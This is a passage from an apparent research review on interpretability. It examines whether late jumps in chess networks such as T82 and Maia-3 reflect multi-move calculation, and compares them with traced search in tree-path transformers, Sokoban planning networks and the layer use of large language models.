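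This rules out a misdirected training objective on these positions, but they were most likely not in T82's training data. A preference that reduces the average error over millions of ordinary positions can still increase the error on a rare sacrifice. On solved puzzles, the final policy was closer to the target than the layer 13 policy in about 93% of cases. The full engine also overcomes the preference when its search can examine 2,048 positions, playing the correct move in 99.1% of forgotten puzzles.

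### Late rises from the same source

The layer 13 figures allow a rough count of what the last layer does across both sets of puzzles. In the solved set, the correct move led after layer 13 in 76.7%, so layer 14 put it on top in about 5,500 puzzles. In the forgotten set, layer 14 took it off the top in 3,781. The last layer gains more solutions than it loses, but it makes large changes in both directions. (Late layers in some language models also override correct answers.)

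A variation of the steering experiment is more directly relevant to jumps. Sandmann and colleagues steered at layer 2, this time towards moves that expose the enemy king, and tracked the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered. In the middle layers, the decoded probability of the correct move stayed close to its value without steering. Although the steering changed a general preference at layer 2, about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the logit lens only at the final layer, twelve layers later.

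If a general preference in the late layers can greatly lower a winning move's probability while the evidence of look-ahead remains, it can presumably raise one too. A winning move's probability might jump late because the move fits the preference or because its main rival doesn't. This is an inference from the forgotten puzzles and the steering results, and Sandmann and colleagues have not shown that it explains any particular jump in a solved puzzle.

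A preference for safety can't explain all of those jumps. Four of the six solved puzzles examined earlier begin with a sacrifice, and layer 14 raised the log-odds of each sacrifice by 1.6 to 2.0. Something in the last layer must have raised them despite the general trend towards safer moves. It may have been a look-ahead result that was already strong enough to outweigh the preference for safety, or a calculation completed in the last layer.

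## Maia-3: a knight fork that appears at one attention layer

The late rises in T82 have several possible causes, and the experiments so far don't isolate one. David Litman narrowed the cause further in Maia-3, where he found a sharp rise at one attention layer and linked it to a single head. The knight fork he studied is so simple that the network may not need to look several moves ahead to find it.

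Litman described this independent investigation in three posts on the forum LessWrong, the last in August 2026. It covers only the smallest Maia-3 model, which has 5 million parameters. The model was set to imitate very strong players (rated 2,700 in the first two posts).

A *knight fork* is a knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. Litman collected 500 from human games on Lichess, all of them attacking the king and the queen. The move could not be a capture, and the opponent could not take the knight straight away. Because the opponent has to answer the check, the knight can usually capture the queen on the next turn. In his first example, Black moves the knight from e4 to f2:

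```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . p q . . p p p
6  p . . . . . . .
5  . . . p . . . .
4  . P . N n . . .
3  P . . Q P P . .
2  . B . . . . P b
1  . . . . . . . K
   a b c d e f g h
```

From f2 the knight attacks the king on h1 and the queen on d3. But Nf2 is also checkmate, because the bishop on h2 covers g1, the queen on c7 protects the bishop, and no white piece can take the knight. This makes it an awkward example, since the game ends before Black could capture the queen, and the network could favour the move without detecting the fork. Litman noticed this and used a different position in the last post, but his original filter did not exclude checkmates.

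### Where the logit crosses 2.5

Litman decoded the network at 18 points: the input, the state after each attention and feed-forward step in the eight layers (numbered 0 to 7), and the final output. On average, the fork's logit starts low and climbs steeply at the later attention steps. In about 92% of positions, it first exceeded 2.5 right after the attention step of layer 5.

A few forks crossed much earlier, some after the attention step of layer 1. In one of these, a pawn, a bishop and a rook protected the landing square. Litman suspects early layers can recognise a well-protected square, which would favour the move early on.

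A king-and-queen fork is nearly always the best move on the board, and in these positions it is always a knight move, so Litman controlled for both move quality and piece type. He repeated the measurement on the second-best move in each position. He also tested the same knight move after removing the enemy queen, moving the enemy king to a safe square, or both.

| Move | First crosses 2.5 after layer 5's attention |
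|---|---|
| Knight fork | 92% |
| Second-best move in the same position | 18% |
| Same knight move, check only | 70% |
| Same knight move, queen attack only | 32% |
| Same knight move, neither threat | 6% |

The 18% figure for second-best moves is strong evidence that layer 5 is not simply where Maia-3 starts to favour good moves. A rise in all the logits could lift the fork past 2.5 without raising it relative to other moves, but this explanation is unlikely because such a rise should also have lifted more of the second-best moves past 2.5 at the same point.

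70% of the check-only moves still cross at layer 5, even though they no longer fork anything. Litman tested whether this was because they were still the best moves, but only 172 of the 500 (34%) were still the network's top choice. If those moves crossed at layer 5 as often as forks do, and the rest as often as second-best moves do, the overall figure would be about 43%. The actual figure is well above that, so the check itself seems to matter. Litman provisionally concluded that Maia-3 recognises forcing moves at layer 5, with forks as the clearest case.

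Crossings for queen attacks without check are more spread out, with 32% at layer 5 and another 29% after the attention step of layer 6.

These percentages depend on the cutoff of 2.5, which Litman calls somewhat arbitrary. A fixed cutoff also treats strong and weak moves differently. As an invented example, suppose the logits of two moves grow in the same proportions, with a quarter of the final value present before layer 5's attention and three quarters after it. A move that ends at 8 goes from 2 to 6 and crosses the cutoff there. A move that ends at 3 goes from 0.75 to 2.25 and crosses later. A move that ends below 2.5 never crosses. Some of the drop from 92% to 6% may therefore reflect how attractive the moves are rather than when the network evaluates them.

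### Adding two threats

The four versions of the knight move also allow a test that needs no cutoff. At each of the 18 points, Litman calculated

I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

where each term is the logit of the knight move on that version of the board. The last term is there because the knight move has some appeal even without a threat, for instance because f2 is a good square. Both single-threat versions include that appeal, so subtracting them removes it twice, and the "neither" version puts it back once.

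For example, suppose the logit is 1 with neither threat, 4 with only the check and 3 with only the queen attack. The check then adds 3 and the queen attack adds 2. If the network just sums these effects, the fork has a logit of 6 and I is 0. If the fork has a logit of 7.5, I is 1.5, which is the amount the network adds for the combination beyond the two separate effects.

Litman expected a positive result because forks are rare and win a queen, so a network might well learn a dedicated feature for them. But the value of I stayed near zero through almost the whole network and rose to about 1.5 only at the end. He concluded that Maia-3 mostly builds the fork from its parts. He thought that if it has a separate fork feature, it probably appears in that last rise, which may or may not be significant.

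This bears on calculation because a real fork is worth much more than the sum of its two threats. White can answer a lone check by moving the king, or a lone attack on the queen by moving the queen, but the fork wins because White cannot do both in one move. If layer 5 had computed that the king must move and the knight then takes the queen, the fork should get a large bonus over the two separate threats at that layer. It gets almost none, although the logit has already risen sharply.

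Adding logits multiplies odds, so an additive network already gives a fork a much higher probability than either threat alone. In the example above, the check multiplies the move's odds against a fixed rival by about 20 and the queen attack by about 7, so together they multiply them by about 148. The edits also change more than the threats. Deleting the queen leaves the opponent hopelessly behind, which may affect how the network scores every move. Finally, the interaction could average near zero even if it is large in individual positions, positive in some and negative in others.

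Adding up the threats a move makes may simply be a good rule for a network that imitates people. People often give check or attack a queen for its own sake, and they are especially likely to play a move that does both.

### Removing head 5

To find out what causes the rise, Litman removed each of the eight heads in layer 5 in turn and reran the network on 100 forks. Removing head 5 lowered the fork's final logit by an average of 2.94, with a standard deviation of 1.27 across positions. Removing any other head changed it by at most 0.14. Without head 5, the fork lost first place in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 when any other head was removed.

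A fall of 2.94 in a move's logit divides its odds against a rival with an unchanged logit by about 19. An effect this large, in the layer where the logit usually crosses the cutoff, makes head 5 the obvious source of much of the rise. Other components also support the fork, since it remained the top move in 38 positions. In a later sweep over 300 forks and all eight layers, head 5 of layer 5 again mattered by far the most.

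The head's attention pattern seemed to explain why. Maia-3's geometric attention bias gives the head a pattern that closely resembles a knight's moves. When the head gathers information for f2 in the first example, this bias adds 3.0 to the attention score for the queen's square and 3.4 to the score for the king's square, while ordinary attention adds 0.6 and 1.4. So the landing square receives information from the squares the knight would attack from there, mostly because of the geometric bias.

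Every position so far had involved a knight move, so the tests could not show whether the head responded to forks, as the natural name "fork detector" would imply, or to knights.

### Pawn forks and pointless knight moves

The last post, *Fork Around and Find Out*, tested this with pawn forks. A pawn can also attack the king and queen at once, and the tactic wins the queen for the same reason. Removing head 5 raised the fork's logit by an average of 0.10 over 250 pawn forks, practically no effect. A sweep of all the heads found none as dominant for pawn forks as the one for knight forks.

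Litman then sorted ordinary knight moves, leaving out captures, checks, promotions and blunders. A move was "good" if it was the network's top choice, and "bad" if it ranked around tenth or lower with a probability of at most 2%. It was "attacking" if it created a threat that needed an answer, and "quiet" if it attacked nothing new.

| Move | Change in its logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| King-and-queen fork by a knight | −2.78 |
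| King-and-queen fork by a pawn | +0.10 |
| Good attacking knight move | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad attacking knight move | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |

A positive number means the head normally lowers the move's logit. So the head raises the logits of good knight moves and lowers those of bad ones, and it lowers aimless moves nearly three times as much as bad attacks. Litman suggests that bad attacks are harder to dismiss because one has to follow the forcing moves to see why they fail. He now calls the head a "knight move auditor" and thinks its main role is to suppress aimless moves.

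Results are similar for knight moves that attack something without a genuine threat. With 400 positions for each kind of target, removing the head raised the move's logit by 0.56 when the target was a queen and by 0.13 when it was a rook. It made no real difference for bishops and lowered the logit by 0.11 for pawns. Yet in one position where attacking the queen was a strong move, removing the head lowered the move's logit by 1.13. The head's effect must therefore depend on whether the threat is real, as well as on the knight's geometry and the type of piece it attacks. Earlier layers could supply some of the information about the threat.

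The revised description is better supported than the original one, but part of it follows from how Litman chose the moves. He defined good and bad moves by the network's own output, so almost any head that affects knight moves would tend to raise the probability of the moves ranked highest in that output and lower the probability of those ranked lowest. This matters less when comparing bad quiet moves with bad attacking moves, because both groups have low probabilities. The phrase "main role" is also debatable, because the effect on forks is about three and a half times as large as the effect on bad quiet moves, although bad quiet moves are surely far more common.

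The shape of the attention pattern is also weak evidence. Litman reports that another pattern resembles a bishop's moves but has no relation to the layer where bishop moves become decodable.

### A threat one move deep

The sharp rise in the knight fork's probability is therefore linked to a known attention head, and it doesn't require the network to calculate a sequence of moves. The network can detect that Nf2 attacks the king and queen by combining the contents of three squares, without representing White's reply or the capture on d3. The squares in between don't matter because a knight jumps over other pieces. One attention step can bring the necessary information to f2, which fits with the rise coming right after an attention step.

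Maia-3 may still represent the capture of the queen. In a fork, the square the knight attacks now is also the square where it will capture on the third move. When f2 draws on d3, it therefore draws on the landing square of a future move, as g6 does when it draws on h4 through L12H12 in T82. The attention pattern alone cannot distinguish a present threat from a represented future capture. The additive scores make the simpler interpretation, a present threat, more likely here, at least up to the last layer. The comparison with T82 is limited, because in that puzzle a different piece moves to h4, after the opponent's reply has opened the file.

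The fork shows that a jump can occur without deep calculation, but it does not support the readout threshold explanation. Litman measured raw logits, so softmax cannot have produced this rise. Head 5 also adds information about how several squares relate to one another, and the final score falls substantially without it, so the jump is not just an existing signal passing a fixed threshold.

It is harder to say how much of the information was new at layer 5. Monroe and colleagues looked for interpretable features in layers 3 and 4 of an earlier checkpoint of the largest Maia-3 model, using a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the output of feed-forward layers from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in layer 3 responds to squares from which the player's knight could give check. Other features respond to forks and pins, most strongly on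 the squares involved.

If the 5-million-parameter model has similar features, it may already have marked f2 as a checking square two layers before the fork's logit jumps. The logit lens could easily miss this, because it skips any later layer that would turn the mark into a higher score for Nf2. In that case, head 5 might mostly convert existing information into a usable form. Litman acknowledges that the lens can miss information this way and says that transcoders would help, but he did not have access to the ones Monroe and colleagues trained.

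None of the three explanations fits perfectly. The network seems to compute something at the jump, but the result is a relation between pieces, not a sequence of moves. Attention does carry information to the landing square, but some of it may be as basic as the king's location, which was already in the input. A threshold determines the layer at which the jump appears, but the jump also reflects a real change in the network.

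### The same weights at other ratings

The three posts do not establish whether the result depends on the model's size and the choice of a very strong player. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested the 23-million-parameter model at 19 ratings from 700 to 2,500. The weights stayed the same and only the rating input changed, so any difference in the results comes from that input.

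He removed each of the model's 128 heads in turn, recorded how much the move's logit changed, and used the sizes of those changes to compute an average layer, which he calls the causal centre of mass:

centre = Σ (layer × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

Suppose a head in layer 2 always contributes 0.6, while a head in layer 5 contributes 0.2 at a low rating and 1.2 at a high one. The centre moves from 2.75 to 4, although nothing has left layer 2. (These are invented numbers.)

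For knight forks, one head in layer 2 contributes between 0.5 and 0.75 logits at every rating. Two deeper heads, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, contribute four to eight times as much at 2,500 as at 700, and at 2,500 they account for 30% of the total effect of all the heads. Where the fork was the top choice at every rating, the fork's centre moved 0.88 layers deeper. The centres of forks by pawns, bishops and rooks moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper.

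The larger model thus relies on several heads, so the single dominant head may be specific to the smallest model. But both models have an important head in layer 5 whose attention pattern follows knight moves.

Litman also used a second cutoff, 75% of each move's own final logit, in place of 2.5. This mostly removes the disadvantage for weak moves. Forks still passed the new cutoff later as the rating rose.

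Litman had predicted the opposite in his first post, expecting stronger settings to make tactics decodable earlier. He now notes that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise, which would fit with deeper layers doing more calculation at higher ratings. But his puzzle results don't favour that interpretation. He measured how much further the solution's centre moved than the centre of the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the shift reflected longer calculation, it should have been larger for longer mates. Sacrifices, which produced some of the strongest signs of look-ahead in T82, had no detectable extra shift.

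Greater confidence doesn't explain the shift either. Even blunders moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper, although the network gave them less probability as the rating rose.

In a matched set of positions, the centre for knight forks moved by 0.86 layers, more than the sum of the shifts for checks alone (0.40) and queen attacks alone (0.34). All types of move shift somewhat, and the sum counts that common shift twice, so the comparison probably understates the difference. The result concerns where the heads act rather than the size of the logit, so it doesn't contradict the earlier additive finding, but it suggests that the 23-million-parameter model may treat a fork as more than two separate threats.

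### One head and the Opera Game

Litman also used the 23-million-parameter model to demonstrate his software on Morphy's queen sacrifice. In *Chessformer Lens App Demo*, removing one of the 128 heads eliminates the network's preference for Qb8+. Litman gives the position, sets the rating to 2,400 and invites users to find the head.

This is a single position, but it shows that the preference can depend on one component even when the winning idea takes three moves. The head might carry information about the mate from d8 to b8. Or it might support queen checks on the back rank in general, much as the supposed fork detector affected all kinds of knight moves. Removing the head would have the same effect on Qb8+ either way.

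The position is also one of the most famous in chess, so the network may have learned the answer. Monroe and colleagues excluded the first ten moves of each game from their main test because networks can easily memorise them, but kept them in the training data. Qb8+ comes at move 16, by which time most games have reached unfamiliar positions. This game may be an exception, because players who know it can aim for the same finish, and the training data include two and a half years of Lichess blitz games.

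The history of preceding boards probably doesn't help here. When earlier positions are missing, Maia-3's standard input repeats the earliest one available, so entering only Morphy's position should fill the history with copies of the same board. The network would have to recognise the position from the pieces alone.

At a rating of 2,400, the network could also predict the move well by recognising the position, because many players at that level know the game and would play Qb8+ without calculating. A remembered answer could still depend on one attention head, because recognition requires the network to combine information from several squares. To distinguish memory from a general mechanism, one could remove the same head in unfamiliar positions with the same mate, and in versions of Morphy's position where the bishop stands on e3 and the sacrifice fails.

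## Small networks whose multi-step search has been traced

The experiments on T82 and Maia-3 show which squares and heads affect a move, but they don't follow a calculation from one step to the next. Researchers have traced calculations this way in smaller networks that solve simpler puzzles, and these cases give a standard for judging the chess results. A step-by-step calculation should leave partial results that a probe can read before the answer is available. Longer problems should need more layers, or more passes through the same layers. Changing a partial result should change the answer predictably. Together, these properties are the *depth signature* of a multi-step calculation.

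### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The input lists the links between nodes in shuffled order, then a goal at the end of a branch, then the root. The network writes the path from root to goal one node at a time. It has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters, about 1% as many as T82. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. There are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees by the paper's formula, so the network can't have memorised the answers.

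Here is a smaller tree, with letters in place of numbers:

```
      R
     / \
    A   B
    |   |
    C   D
       / \
      E   G
```

The network is at R, the goal is G, and the next node must be A or B. The links from R don't show which one leads to G, so the network has to follow links further down the tree.

The network works backwards from the goal. In the input, each link takes up two positions, the parent and then the child. Layer 1 copies the parent into the child's position, which then holds the whole link. It also copies the goal into the last position, where the network makes its prediction. In each later layer, the attention head finds the link whose child is the node most recently copied into the last position, and copies that link's parent there.

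| Layer | Node added at the last position | Link used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | none (this is the goal) |
| 2 | D | D to G |
| 3 | B | B to D |
| 4 | R | R to B |

At layer 4 the chain reaches R, where the network currently is, so the node found just before it, B, is the right choice.

The number of layers needed grows with the distance to the goal. B arrives at layer 3 because G is three links away from R. If the goal were five links away, the right choice would arrive at layer 5 and the root at layer 6. Layer 1 only prepares the links, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 links this way, which is five here.

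To check this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used *causal scrubbing*, which swaps results that should be interchangeable. If layer 3 only records the node two links above the goal, then its output could come from any other tree where B is two links above the goal, however different the rest of that tree is. They made such swaps and calculated how much of the network's performance survived:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

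Here L_scrubbed is the prediction error after the swap, L_random is the error from rating every possible output equally, and L_model is the error of the intact network. For goals up to five links away, the network kept nearly 100% of its performance after the swap.

This is strong evidence that each head writes the node the account predicts. The swaps test the last part of the depth signature slightly indirectly, because they were meant to leave the answer unchanged. A more direct test would be to write A in place of B at layer 3 and see whether the network then moves to A.

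### When the goal is too far away

In some of the 16-node trees, the goal is more than five links from the root. For these, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It does this at input positions whose own content is no longer needed, such as the commas, which it uses as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. At each one, the network climbs from one node, in the same layers in which it climbs from the goal at the last position. Register tokens come before the goal in the input, and each position can only use information from earlier ones, so the starting nodes can't depend on the goal. One register token, for example, usually starts from node 6.

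The network then merges the paths. Suppose the last position holds a path from the goal up to node X, and a register token holds a path from X to a node three links higher. A single attention step can join the two paths, which moves the search up three links.

A probe could read the stored paths after layer 4 with an F1 score of 93 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed items and false alarms). Patching the register tokens with states from another tree did not change the predictions for paths of up to four links, barely changed them for five, and had a large effect for longer paths, as would be expected if the network needs the stored paths only when climbing from the goal isn't enough.

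The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb that raises the logits of the current node's children if they have children themselves. A leaf can't lead to a goal several links away, so this rules out some wrong moves. It wouldn't help in the tree above, because A and B both have children.

The rule appears suddenly in the last two layers. A probe for the current node's children scores 0 after layer 4, 48 after layer 5 and 98 after layer 6. So even in a network that demonstrably searches several steps deep, a sharp late change can come from a mechanism that looks only one step ahead. Causal scrubbing fails for these two layers on long paths. When the researchers treated those layers' heads as part of the climb, the network made confident but wrong predictions.

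### How many layers does another step need?

If each layer adds one link to a path, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the path's length. Merging paths can take far fewer layers, because joining two paths of equal length doubles the reach. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found an algorithm of this kind in transformers trained on graphs, which are nodes joined by links and need not form a tree. The vector for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and successive layers merge these sets. The algorithm accounted for almost all the test examples.

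*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) concludes on theoretical grounds that a transformer with L layers can always follow any chain of fewer than 2^(L−1) steps, and one of up to (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps if the facts come in a favourable order. A three-layer network should therefore manage three steps every time and four steps some of the time, but not five. In the paper's experiment, a trained three-layer network was 100% accurate at three steps, 46.1% at four and 25.1% at five.

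*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) gives a limit of 3^L links for a transformer with L layers deciding whether two nodes are connected. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with at least three layers can run a depth-first search that looks 1 + 2^(L−3) links ahead. The table shows the value of each formula at different depths, including T82's 15 layers.

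| Source of the formula | 3 layers | 6 layers | 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues, without merging | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Ma and Sojoudi | 2 | 9 | 4,097 |
| *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks*, any order | 3 | 31 | 16,383 |
| *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* | 27 | 729 | about 14 million |

The formulas concern different tasks, and they describe what a network of a given depth could do, not what training will produce. Chess is also harder than following links, because the opponent chooses half the moves. But if the reach doubles with each layer, the last merge covers half the total distance. This undermines one argument against late calculation, that two or three layers are too few to work out a line of several moves.

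Trained networks often fall well short of these limits. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that models struggled on larger graphs regardless of model size, even when they could write out intermediate steps. In the connectivity study, a one-layer network should be able to handle graphs up to three links across, and it learned the proper algorithm when trained on graphs up to that size. It failed to generalise when the training graphs were at most two links across, and began to rely on a shortcut when they were up to four. Chess may well resemble the four-link case, because many positions involve lines longer than any fixed network can follow, which could push training towards rules of thumb.

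A network can also solve a multi-step problem without taking the steps in order. *Spectral Journey* (2025) studied a transformer that predicts shortest paths and found that it relies on distances between its learned vectors for the graph's links. The paper contrasts this with the layer-by-layer search that Brinkmann and colleagues found. Such a network may produce a path of several steps without having a partial path to read or using an extra layer for each extra link.

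### Plans on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The Sokoban networks that researchers have studied most closely are recurrent networks, not transformers. They run the same layers repeatedly and carry their internal state from one move to the next.

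The main design runs its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Its state has the same grid layout as the board, and information mostly spreads from each square to its neighbours. A plan therefore has to grow across the board, so it is easier to follow than in a transformer, where attention can link any two squares at once. These networks were trained with rewards for solving levels and were given no search program or explicit model of the game.

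Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes predicted far better from the network's state than from the raw board. The predictions, plotted as arrows, form routes that usually connect boxes to targets, though often with a few mistakes.

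The network extends several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It also revises routes that would cause problems. In one level, it first planned to push a box down into a corridor, where the box would have blocked the player's way to another box. Over the next few passes, it replaced this plan with a longer route that kept the corridor clear.

To test whether longer problems need more computation, Bush and colleagues built levels with a trap. The player starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target at the mouth of a corridor, but doing so makes the level impossible because another box and target are at the far end. The researchers then made the player stand still for up to five moves before acting, so that the network could keep computing.

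| Length of the corridor in squares | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses needed to solve at least half the levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each pause adds nine layers of computation, which was enough for the network to handle corridors about four squares longer. In the longest corridors, the decoded plan at first included the fatal push. The plan then extended backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the first move changed once the route reached the corridor's mouth.

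Extra time also helps on ordinary levels, though by less. Showing the network the first board ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network of this kind sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training rewards this behaviour. The plan becomes longer and more accurate over those first few moves.

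Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of how the plan grows. The network's state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and the researchers could read the plan from 59 of them without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right.

Some of the network's weights extend the plan by copying a high value from each square to the next one along the route. Others let the route turn a corner. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads to a dead end. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route is left. Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed broadly the same structure.

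### Changing a plan halfway

Editing the plans also changes the route the network takes. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's state to favour the long one. They marked the squares of the short route as unused and added a direction only at the start of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. For edits to the player's path, the network took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. For edits to a box's path, the rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

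Because Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues knew how the plan grows, they could make more specific predictions:

- If negative values at walls make the network abandon a dead end, changing their sign should stop it from doing so. In one level, the plan then ran straight through a wall.
- If the network prefers whichever route connects first, a head start should make it choose a longer one. The researchers wrote two partial routes into its state, 13 and 7 squares long in total, with two squares left to fill in on each. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares on the longer route, it chose the shorter one.
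- If plans fade because the extension weights are too weak for large boards, stronger weights should help. The original network solved a zigzag level only up to 15 squares across, and multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised this to 25.

The patching experiments on T82 are less specific because they only damage a planned line. They don't replace it with another line and get the network to play that line's first move.

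The Sokoban account is also incomplete. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change sometimes alters the plan. Bush and colleagues also tested a version of Pac-Man and found little sign of the player-movement plan they had decoded in Sokoban. A plan covering only the next 16 moves was easier to decode, but they call these results very preliminary.

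### Would the answer's probability jump?

These studies mainly measure partial paths, plans and final choices, not the probability of the answer after each layer, so they don't settle whether that probability rises gradually or abruptly. The mechanisms they traced still give some idea of what to expect.

In the tree transformer, whether A or B is right can't be determined from the climb from G to D, only once the chain reaches B. The climb therefore provides no basis for raising B's probability gradually. A jump would be natural at the last steps of the search, and it would come later for more distant goals. The earlier steps would already be readable in the layers before the jump. The Sokoban corridors suggest something similar, since the plan grows over many passes but the first move changes only when the route reaches the corridor's mouth.

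The Sokoban network also has a built-in form of late transfer. Separate channels pick out the next move from the plan at the player's current square. In the last of the three passes, another set spreads this move over the whole board, where the output layer reads it. The route may have been in place for many moves by then, but someone who decoded only the output would see the move appear at the end of each cycle.

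T82 makes a single pass through its layers, so the closest comparison is a non-recurrent Sokoban network with 24 blocks of layers that Bush and colleagues also tested. Their probes for box movements improved until about layer 10, and those for the player's movements until about layer 16, and each then got worse. They suggest that the network first plans where the boxes should go and then works out how the player should move. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the plan for the boxes was complete by layer 10, with 14 layers left.

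## Language models: what the later layers do

Large language models, like the 24-block Sokoban network, may do much of their computation well before the last layer. Their later layers seem to do much less new computation than the earlier ones, and mostly adjust the probabilities of the next word. If chess networks worked the same way, a late jump in a move's probability would be more likely to come from how the later layers adjust the output than from multi-move calculation.

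### Leaving out one layer at a time

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deeper models combine more intermediate results or spread the same work over more layers. Among 132 open models, the deeper ones scored better on benchmarks even after controlling for width. For most of their experiments, they used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on ten school arithmetic problems. They repeated many of the measurements on smaller and larger Llama models and on three Qwen 3 models from Alibaba.

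They first compared the size of each layer's output with the size of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio falls sharply near the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. Part of the fall is expected because the stream is a running sum that grows as layers add to it.

Csordás and colleagues therefore also measured the direction of each layer's output relative to the stream. A negative cosine similarity means that the layer partly erases what is there, a positive one means that it strengthens it, and a value near zero suggests that it writes something new. In much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the layers partly erase existing content. The sign changes around the middle, and the later layers mostly strengthen existing content. They point out that a layer can strengthen old features and write new ones at the same time, in which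 case this measure won't show the new ones.

The layer-skipping experiment is more relevant to late jumps. Csordás and colleagues ran the model normally, ran it again with one layer left out, and recorded how much the output of every later layer changed. Leaving out a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the layers after it, even though it harmed the final prediction about as much as leaving out an earlier layer. If the late layers carried out successive steps of a calculation, leaving one out should have disrupted the layers that followed.

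In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for the earlier words of a text and measured the effect on later words. Skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference, apart from a few at the very top, so the model hardly uses what those layers compute about a word when it processes later ones. The logit lens results are consistent with this, since the decoded predictions start to approach the final ones at about the same depth. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the output distribution using information already in the stream.

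### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use their later layers more on longer problems, as the depth signature requires. Their depth score is a weighted average of layer numbers, like Litman's causal centre of mass for Maia-3. They computed it for mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and for factual questions that chain together more and more facts, with 20 examples at each level. The score stayed flat in both cases.

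This result is weaker than it looks, because the score counts a layer as important only if it affects later words. If a model works out the last step of a problem in its late layers, just as it is about to write the answer, that step affects the word being written, so the score would mostly miss it.

Csordás and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the state of one word at one layer with an uninformative average, which shows up to which layer the model still needs that word. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers and operations stopped mattering at about the same depth, near the middle layers. A model that calculated from left to right should have needed the later operations until deeper layers. The result was less clear for a question that chains two facts.

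They also compared a shallow model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers), with a deeper one, Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the deep model's state from the shallow model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the layers halfway through each model, so the deep model appears to be a stretched version of the shallow one. However, this is a single pair of models, and a map that predicts most of a state can still miss a small part that is new and important.

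One exception was Qwen 3 32B, which seems to use all its layers. Its early layers work largely independently, and it starts to combine their results only around layer 40. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic were another exception, using more depth for later steps. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of problem had only a marginal effect. Using a fixed depth is therefore probably a result of training on general text, and other training can produce a different pattern.

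### Two later tests

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the main measurements on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, including versions trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. They located the change between the two halves of the network in several ways. One was to find the layer at which the average cosine similarity turns positive. Another was to find the layer at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum.

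| Model | Measure | Everyday situations | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 28 layers | cosine turns positive | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| | lens gap halves | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 32B, 64 layers | cosine turns positive | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| | lens gap halves | 60 | 58 | 58 |

Neither measure moves steadily deeper as problems get harder, and models trained for long reasoning show no consistent shift either. Hu and colleagues think that such training makes a model better at reasoning over many words without much changing how it computes each word.

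The table also gives a reason to be cautious about the logit lens. In the 7B model, the layers switch from erasing to strengthening about two thirds of the way through, but the decoded output is still far from the final output until the last three or four layers.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that the earlier tests had missed an effect because those tests defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many words. They used short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and had the model complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with one word. The stories link two to ten relationships, so difficulty is easy to control, and the model has to do the whole computation before it produces that word.

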